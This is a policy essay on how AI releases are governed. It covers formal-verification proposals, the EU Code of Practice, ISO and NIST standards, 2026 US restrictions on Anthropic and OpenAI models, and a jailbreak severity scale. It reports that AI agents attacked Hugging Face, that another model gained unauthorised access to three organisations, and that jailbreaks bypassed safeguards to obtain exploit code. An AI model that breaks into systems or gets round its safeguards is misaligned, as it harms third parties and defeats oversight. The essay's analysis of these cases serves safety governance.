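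The regulator could instead specify something easier to define, such as a list of forbidden passages. A developer could prove that a filter blocks every answer containing one of them about as easily as it could prove the tank safe. But a user could get around the filter by asking for a paraphrase or splitting the request into ten harmless-looking questions. Alternatively, a second AI model could check whether each answer is dangerous. The proof would then show only that the second model had approved every answer, and the guarantee would not cover its mistakes. Developers' existing classifiers have the same weakness.

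The world model is an even harder problem, because it has to cover what people do with an answer. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting it, much as the tank's model allows for any inflow up to 30 litres. But a cautious model of all possible users would have to include a skilled attacker who lacks only one fact. Almost any useful answer about chemistry might supply that fact, so the verifier would have to block nearly all such answers.

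Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, accepts much of this. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann writes that the approach is not promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, but that it suits systems scientists already understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. This is a major concession for release decisions, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are general-purpose language models.

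### The argument that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed a stricter rule that powerful AI must consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips would check the proof and would not run anything without one. AI could write the code and the proof but not the program that checks them. That program can be very simple, and one existing proof checker is 300 lines long.

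They compared the rule to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy government experts before it sells a medicine. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

Tegmark and Omohundro called proof the only path to controllable AGI. They based this on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They also relied on the fact that a computer has a finite number of states. They reasoned that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, which a sufficiently powerful AI system might find.

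The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a proof exists, but the proof might be too long for anyone to find or store. A system could therefore be safe even though nobody can prove it. The theorem also applies only to the formal description of the system, so it would not help with a physical fault such as a stuck valve.

Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that the inner workings of language models appear "far too messy" for easy verification. They expected developers to use neural networks to discover useful methods, then convert those methods into ordinary code. Tegmark has described doing this with a network that had learned to add numbers, and called it a toy example. If their rule had been law in June 2026, officials would have had a clear answer about both companies' models, but the same answer would have applied to every other language model.

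### How much the world model leaves out

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson uses the Mars rover Perseverance to show how narrow existing proofs are. Engineers verified properties of its landing software but had no proof that the landing would succeed or that the computer's hardware would work. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk.

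Ammann replies that engineers can watch for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup system. In the tank, a second sensor could close a separate valve if the water keeps rising after the controller has closed the first valve. Ammann also suggests short-term guarantees that engineers would renew. If the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, a one-day guarantee provides about 99.86% confidence. Renewing it daily would reduce the yearly risk only if the check at each renewal could detect a faulty assumption.

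Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the UK's research programme in this area, answered that the 2024 paper calls for a quantified limit on harm. That is a fair reading, though Tegmark and Omohundro often write about what an AI system "provably cannot do".

Proponents can also seek guarantees about equipment an attacker would need, instead of about the language model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that reject dangerous sequences. Dickson objects that the only precise way to predict a new virus's effects is to simulate its activity in a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced biological simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

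Ammann's answer is another over-approximation. The machine would refuse to make any virus with a protein that could help it enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the wider biosecurity system built on such checks is too hard for now. The check would not stop every danger because, as Dickson points out, someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. A machine that refuses to make any pathogen on a fixed list would be much easier to verify, but it would not stop new ones.

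The proponents' most general reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and theirs makes them explicit. This is an advantage for a regulator, who can ask the tank's owner to justify the figure of 30 litres. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argued that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer still has to show that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Nobody has a suitable world model for language models, so for them that seems the better use of an evaluator's time.

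### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into these ideas. In 2025, ARIA wrote on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme aimed to develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper.

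ARIA originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect.

ARIA has since dropped much of the plan. In an interview published in November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped a competition for machine-learning teams shortly before applications closed. It expected to choose no winner, because general frontier models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. It moved the £18 million to software tools. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, because developers had made powerful models openly available sooner than it expected, which left less to gain from demonstrating a safer way to offer them. Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded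 AI*, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027 and focuses on cybersecurity. It is building open-source tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also lists eight new projects, with £22 million in total funding, that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The team on an earlier project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

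The programme offers evidence for both sides of the dispute between Achiam and Ecoffet. A publicly funded group set out to develop safety standards and changed course before it had a rule for releasing models, which fits Achiam's complaint. But one of its main reasons for changing course was that companies were releasing capable models faster than anyone could build the safer alternative, which supports Ecoffet's side.

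### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Finding proofs used to be a major obstacle. A team needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. AI has now made finding proofs far easier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied the same ability to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines.

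The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs instead cover every input under 64 megabytes at 239 places where the tests feed data into the libraries, on a modelled chip and operating system. Within those limits, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, though it could still give a wrong answer.

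These proofs have the same three parts as the tank's, and they worked because the specification and the world model could be written down. Everyone agrees that a library should not crash, and chip designers publish what each instruction does. A language model also runs on chips, so a developer might prove that the software running it never crashes. But that proof would not cover whether the model's answers are dangerous, which depends on what people do with them. The model's weights are also hard to analyse because they have no labelled parts, like the functions in code, that a prover can handle one at a time. Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools.

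This supports Dickson's prediction that AI would help more with proving than with modelling and specification. Researchers are working on the latter two, which are harder. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models that people can verify, but this is still a proposal.

| | Water tank | Software libraries | Language model and weapons |
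|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One controller | 239 entry points, with inputs under 64 megabytes | Every user and conversation |
| Measurement | A proof with two cases | Computer-checked proofs | No known method |
| Pass mark | Never above 1,000 litres | No crash, memory error or failed check | No workable definition of "help" |
| Consequence of a fail | Redesign the controller | Fix the bug and try again | No release, under Tegmark and Omohundro's rule |
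| Outside verification | Read the proof and inspect the tank | Rerun the proof checker | Nothing yet to check |

No developer has publicly based a frontier release on a guarantee about what its model will say or do.

Proofs could still help with the ordinary software around a model. For example, a developer could try to prove that every chat passes through the weapons filter before the user sees an answer, because that is a property of the code. Trying to prove this might have exposed the gap that left contractors' chats unfiltered at Anthropic, if the specification had covered their accounts. An official could reasonably ask for such a proof before a release, but would still need other evidence that the filter recognises dangerous answers.

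## The EU Code of Practice and the formal standards bodies

Governments began to set out procedures in 2023 for deciding whether to release a frontier model, because they could not wait for researchers to find a way to prove that a language model is safe. The first procedures were advice, and by 2025 the EU had a code of practice that developers could follow to comply with its AI Act. Formal standards bodies were also working on AI standards, as Cihon had urged in 2019.

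### Britain's menu and the Seoul pledge

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) appeared five days before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit. It described nine kinds of practice, from evaluating models to auditing their training data. The government called the list a "potential menu" and stressed that companies did not have to follow it.

The part of the government's document closest to a release standard described if-then commitments like those in Anthropic's first policy, including preparations for a pause. The government said the thresholds for these commitments should be testable, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met one. But it did not write any thresholds itself, and it warned that the science of evaluation was too new for a fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably.

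In May 2024, 16 companies committed to some of these measures in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

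That is a clear consequence for failing, but nobody could enforce it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the frameworks of eight developers and could not find one from Zhipu, by then called Z.ai. Governments had also promised shared risk thresholds, as the UK government announced in Seoul, but the next summit, in France, ended without any.

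### The EU Code's release procedure

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", usually those above its compute threshold, to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, but it gives little detail on how. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers severe risks.

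The chapter's vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2024 proposal on risk thresholds, and Marta Ziosi, who has since co-written *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. This is good evidence for Ecoffet's side of the argument, because AI safety researchers helped write an official document about release decisions.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A signatory first writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It then takes each new model through the following steps:

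1. Identify the risks. The developer must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It looks for others and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
2. Analyse each risk. The developer tests the model and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, either as a number or in words such as "moderate". Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios.
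3. Compare the results with risk tiers, which the developer has defined in its framework, mainly by what a model can do.
4. Add a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements to the model, and users who get around the safeguards.
5. Decide whether to proceed. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
6. Report to the AI Office by release day, explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion invalid.

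Independent outsiders must also test the model unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified, or the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that counts as safe. The second exception should seldom apply to a frontier model, which usually outperforms its predecessors.

The reporting rules are more demanding than California's. A report must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. An official could use these samples to spot a badly run test, such as one where the model kept failing because of a software bug. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Unlike SB 53's rule, this one would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

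### Who sets the tiers

The most important wording is in the two measures on accepting risk. The first requires developers to "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" that are measurable and include at least one tier the model has not reached. The second lets them proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable", which each developer determines using its own tiers.

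Suppose two developers build equally capable models and give them the same 40 hacking tasks. The figures are invented.

| | Cautious developer | Lenient developer |
|---|---|---|
| Score at which the risk becomes unacceptable | 20 | 30 |
| Model's score | 18 | 18 |
| Safety margin | 5 | 2 |
| Score plus margin | 23 | 20 |
| Decision | Add safeguards before release | Release |

Each developer has a measurable tier that its model has not reached, and each has added a margin. The AI Office could object that the lenient developer's tier is not "appropriate", or that its framework fails the Code's state-of-the-art requirement. But the Code contains no figure that the Office could cite.

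Real thresholds differ just as much. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' frameworks with the Code's measure on risk tiers and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly described their thresholds in words, while xAI used numbers. xAI's model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test. xAI had not linked either number to a particular threat or safeguard. Numerical thresholds can also be lenient, since a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have met the one for MASK.

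CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers have to set their criteria in advance, so they cannot relax them when a release is due. This is better than deciding case by case, but the protection is incomplete. A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before release, but it may also update the framework, and the Code does not clearly rule out doing so during those two weeks. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under the Code, the AI Office would at least receive such a change and the reasons for it within five business days.

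METR (2025) published a template for the kind of framework the Code requires, with some example wording and some blanks for the company to fill in. The Code similarly provides a structure but leaves the developer to set the thresholds.

### What the AI Office has done

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Act's duties for these developers began that August, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage with them informally. In June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, the Office still had no power to compel a developer to do anything.

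That changed on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the maximum fine for breaking the rules as 3% of annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

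The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies received requests. Most of the requests concerned copyright. Euractiv reported that only some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

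The harder cases involve AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office sent requests to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission, November) confirms that the Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment and what they had changed since.

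Lawyers quoted in the press dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still in testing. The Code covers development as well as release, so if the exemption applies, signatories have promised more than the Office can enforce.

The Office is also short of people who can check a developer's evidence. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office, but the EU does not expect its expanded capacity to evaluate models to be operational until 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*.

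Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. In late November, campaigners were still urging it to go beyond requests for information, in an open letter that Stuart Russell also signed and that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU must be able to verify claims about matters such as compute and test results.

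### What the formal standards cover

The best-known formal AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal audits an organisation uses to oversee its AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

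The certificate applies to the management process, not to any model. The cautious and lenient developers in the example could both hold one, since each had a documented process and followed it. The equivalent for pressure vessels would be a certificate that the factory is well run, with no test of whether a particular tank leaks. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts general risk-management advice to AI. It is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

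In 2023 the European Commission asked the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The committee missed its original 2025 deadline, and its first draft for the Act, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. The rules that the draft is meant to support will now apply from December 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

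That request did not cover frontier models as such. The Act lets developers of these models rely on the Code until a European standard exists, so the Code is officially a stopgap. Samwald and colleagues allowed for this by noting that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same subjects.

The formal document that comes closest to addressing release decisions is AI 800-1, guidance on misuse risk from NIST, the US government's standards agency. NIST issued drafts in July 2024 and January 2025. The guidance advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect its weights, measure the risk, and deploy the model only once they have managed that risk. It is voluntary and leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

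None of these documents contains a test method or a pass mark for a frontier model, partly because an ISO standard typically takes about three years to write. A committee that started writing capability tests in December 2023, when the leading public model was a version of GPT-4, would be publishing them in December 2026 for models that are long out of date.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 governments and companies tried again to agree on common principles, in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups signed it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked four months earlier.

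Signatories of the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". But they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call was too weak. The Paris Call is weaker on thresholds than the Seoul pledge, which required each company to set some.

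### Developers' definitions and flexible rules

| | Scope | Measurement | Pass mark | Consequence of a fail | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK paper | Frontier developers, as advice | Evaluations, with no named test | Testable thresholds that the company writes | Preparation for a pause | External evaluators, as a suggestion |
| Seoul pledge | Signatories' frontier models | The company's choice | The company's own "intolerable" level | No development or deployment | Published frameworks |
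| EU Code | Models with systemic risk on the EU market | State-of-the-art tests that the developer chooses | The developer's own tiers, plus a margin | No release until the risk is acceptable | External evaluators and the AI Office |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | An audit of the management process | Meeting the standard's requirements | No certificate | An outside auditor |
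| NIST draft | General-purpose models open to serious misuse | Tests that the developer chooses | The developer's own limit | Delayed or restricted deployment | Outside testing, as a suggestion |

The EU Code does best overall, because it sets out a full procedure and is backed by a regulator that can demand evidence. An official in June 2026 could have used its reporting requirements as a list of what to request from a developer. If Anthropic was offering Claude Fable 5 in the EU, the AI Office should already have had a report on the model, or at least an interim one. The official would still have had to decide whether the developer's tiers were strict enough.

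Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. For example, OpenAI chose to count refusals as correct answers when it tested GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology. Martino Lena finds that choice defensible, but argues that it was a judgement about which kind of error is worse, and that nothing obliged OpenAI to present it as one. More evaluators would not solve this if they all graded the model against the developer's criteria.

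The case for flexibility is also strong, and Martino Lena accepts much of it, calling the hope that regulators will set fixed safety standards "overly optimistic" when the technology changes so fast. The proposed remedy is for the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Each developer would explain its choices under the same headings. Readers could then compare the cautious developer's limit of 20 with the lenient developer's 30, though the list would not settle which was right.

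The AI Office can also already do more than the complaint implies. The Code defines the "state of the art" as going beyond what developers accept among themselves, so a company cannot defend a weak framework by showing that its rivals' frameworks are equally weak. Signatories must interpret the Code in line with any guidance from the Office. The Office could therefore publish a minimum tier for each of the four named risks and revise it every year, without waiting for a new law or an ISO committee. Developers could still choose stricter tiers and better tests.

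The Office would have to defend those numbers against companies that know far more about their models than its 40 safety staff do. Martino Lena's list could help by showing where most developers already set their limits, but the Office would need its own reasons for asking them to go further.

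## The US government's model restrictions and review framework of 2026

The EU published its procedure for release decisions and let developers set the thresholds. In June 2026 the US government instead decided to set its own threshold for models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to keep that threshold classified. It restricted two of Anthropic's models ten days after ordering officials to develop the threshold, well before they had finished.

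### Voluntary testing and the order of 2 June

Until then, the government had relied on voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute thought this was enough, because developers could share any model with new capabilities a few weeks early and the government could respond to threats without a new law. But because the testing was voluntary, a developer could still release a model that had done badly.

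Anthropic's Mythos changed the administration's attitude. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House, after promising to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to do two things:

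- Develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
- Design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with the government to choose those partners.

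The public may have to wait longer than 30 days for a model, because the government's 30-day period comes before the release to partners. GPT-5.6 later spent 13 days with selected partners. A model that spent the full 30 days with the government and then 13 days with partners would reach the public after 43 days. Under a draft from May, which allowed the government 90 days, it would have taken 103. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials had wanted to cut the period to 14 days.

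The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praised the benchmark as the foundation a workable mandatory system would need, and a stronger one than President Biden's 2023 order. The benchmark tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but it only determines which models the government reviews. The order does not state what result should stop a release, and a model that was dangerous only in biology could fall outside it.

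### From release to restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The next day, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts.

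On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Two weeks later, the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office asked OpenAI to limit the upcoming launch of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American AI company. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to around 20 organisations, which it did not name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

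That same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. On 8 July the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a general launch, and the model launched the next day.

OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but also said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that "voluntary" meant little by then, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank also points out that the 2 June order disclaimed any mandatory licence for AI models.

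The directive did not strictly break that promise, because the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models and the Commerce Department used export-control law. It is doubtful that this law was suitable. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that the department has said potential access to something does not count as releasing it, and a model's future answers do not exist yet. The department could have tried to list the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

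The restriction also affected allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

### Competing accounts of the bypass

The directive followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered.

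Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters block as a precaution. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These results are fairly strong evidence that what the Amazon report contained added little risk beyond what other models already posed, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have achieved with the same technique.

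The administration based its case on who had reported the jailbreak. It said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had got past the safeguards, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model offline. While the model was still unavailable, CNAS judged that the severity of the jailbreak "remains contested".

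The two sides were closer to agreement by the time the government lifted the controls. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the case for the directive looks weak, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly only that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

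The US government did not restrict GPT-5.5, although CNAS reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for it, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. The government may have had good reasons to treat Fable 5 differently, such as its greater underlying ability, but it had no published rule explaining why Fable 5's narrower jailbreak called for a stronger response. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

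As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give government officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a shared, voluntary industry standard. None of these promises defines what result would justify another restriction.

### What is known of the August framework

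The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline, but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also secret, but the framework is not classified. Asked about this, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials reviewed the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

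Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the government's review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. A test of an earlier version might miss abilities that the developer adds later.

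The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The practical argument for it is that officials cannot recall a published model and have little influence over the Chinese developers who publish many of the best ones. But those are reasons to test an American open model before its release, when a warning could still help. The exemption may also undermine reviews of closed models. DeepSeek's V4 was three to six months behind the frontier, so an ability that officials spent 30 days examining in a closed model could appear in an unreviewed open model within half a year.

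The clearest known use of the framework is the review of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed Astra before release. He called the review productive and voluntary, adding "we of course did it". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the September launch with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days.

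Neither OpenAI nor the government has said which tests officials ran, what they found, or whether they asked for any changes. OpenAI's own policy also called for strong safeguards on a Critical model, so it is unclear whether the government's review affected the release. As of mid-October, the framework was unpublished, and Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

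### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The June dispute produced one public document that an official could use, a scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic drafted it with Microsoft, Google, other Glasswing partners and Amazon, whose report had led to the directive. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the task to rating software flaws, which the security industry spent two decades learning to standardize. Since nobody can prevent every jailbreak, developers need to know which ones to deal with first.

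The draft that Anthropic published in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), scores each finding on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available? The top score is 4, for help that matches an expert or greatly speeds one up.
- Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack does it work on?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill does an attacker need to turn it into a working attack?
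- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

An assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, a critical finding is 125 times (5^3) as serious as a low one. The assessor can raise the provisional level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the finding CJS-0.

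Two hypothetical findings show how this works. In the first, anyone can get a model to find flaws in thousands of old websites, but free scanning tools find the same flaws. In the second, a model finds one serious, previously unknown flaw in software that most banks use. No other tool or model can find it, but the researcher needed months of specialist work to get this result and has told only the developer.

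| | Flaws in old websites | Flaw in banking software |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not needed | 0, because it works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed | Low, because it takes great skill and many attempts |
| Discoverability | Not needed | 0, because a trusted researcher is keeping it secret |
| Provisional level | CJS-0 | Below CJS-4 |
| Final level | CJS-0, unless the assessor raises it | Up to CJS-4, if the assessor raises it |

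The first result is sensible, because a jailbreak can be easy, public and broad without making anyone more dangerous. The second is less settled. Adding up the scores makes the finding look moderate, because three low scores offset the highest possible capability gain. Anthropic anticipated this and lists a novel critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level. But the draft does not say by how much, so two careful assessors could agree on every score and still choose different final levels.

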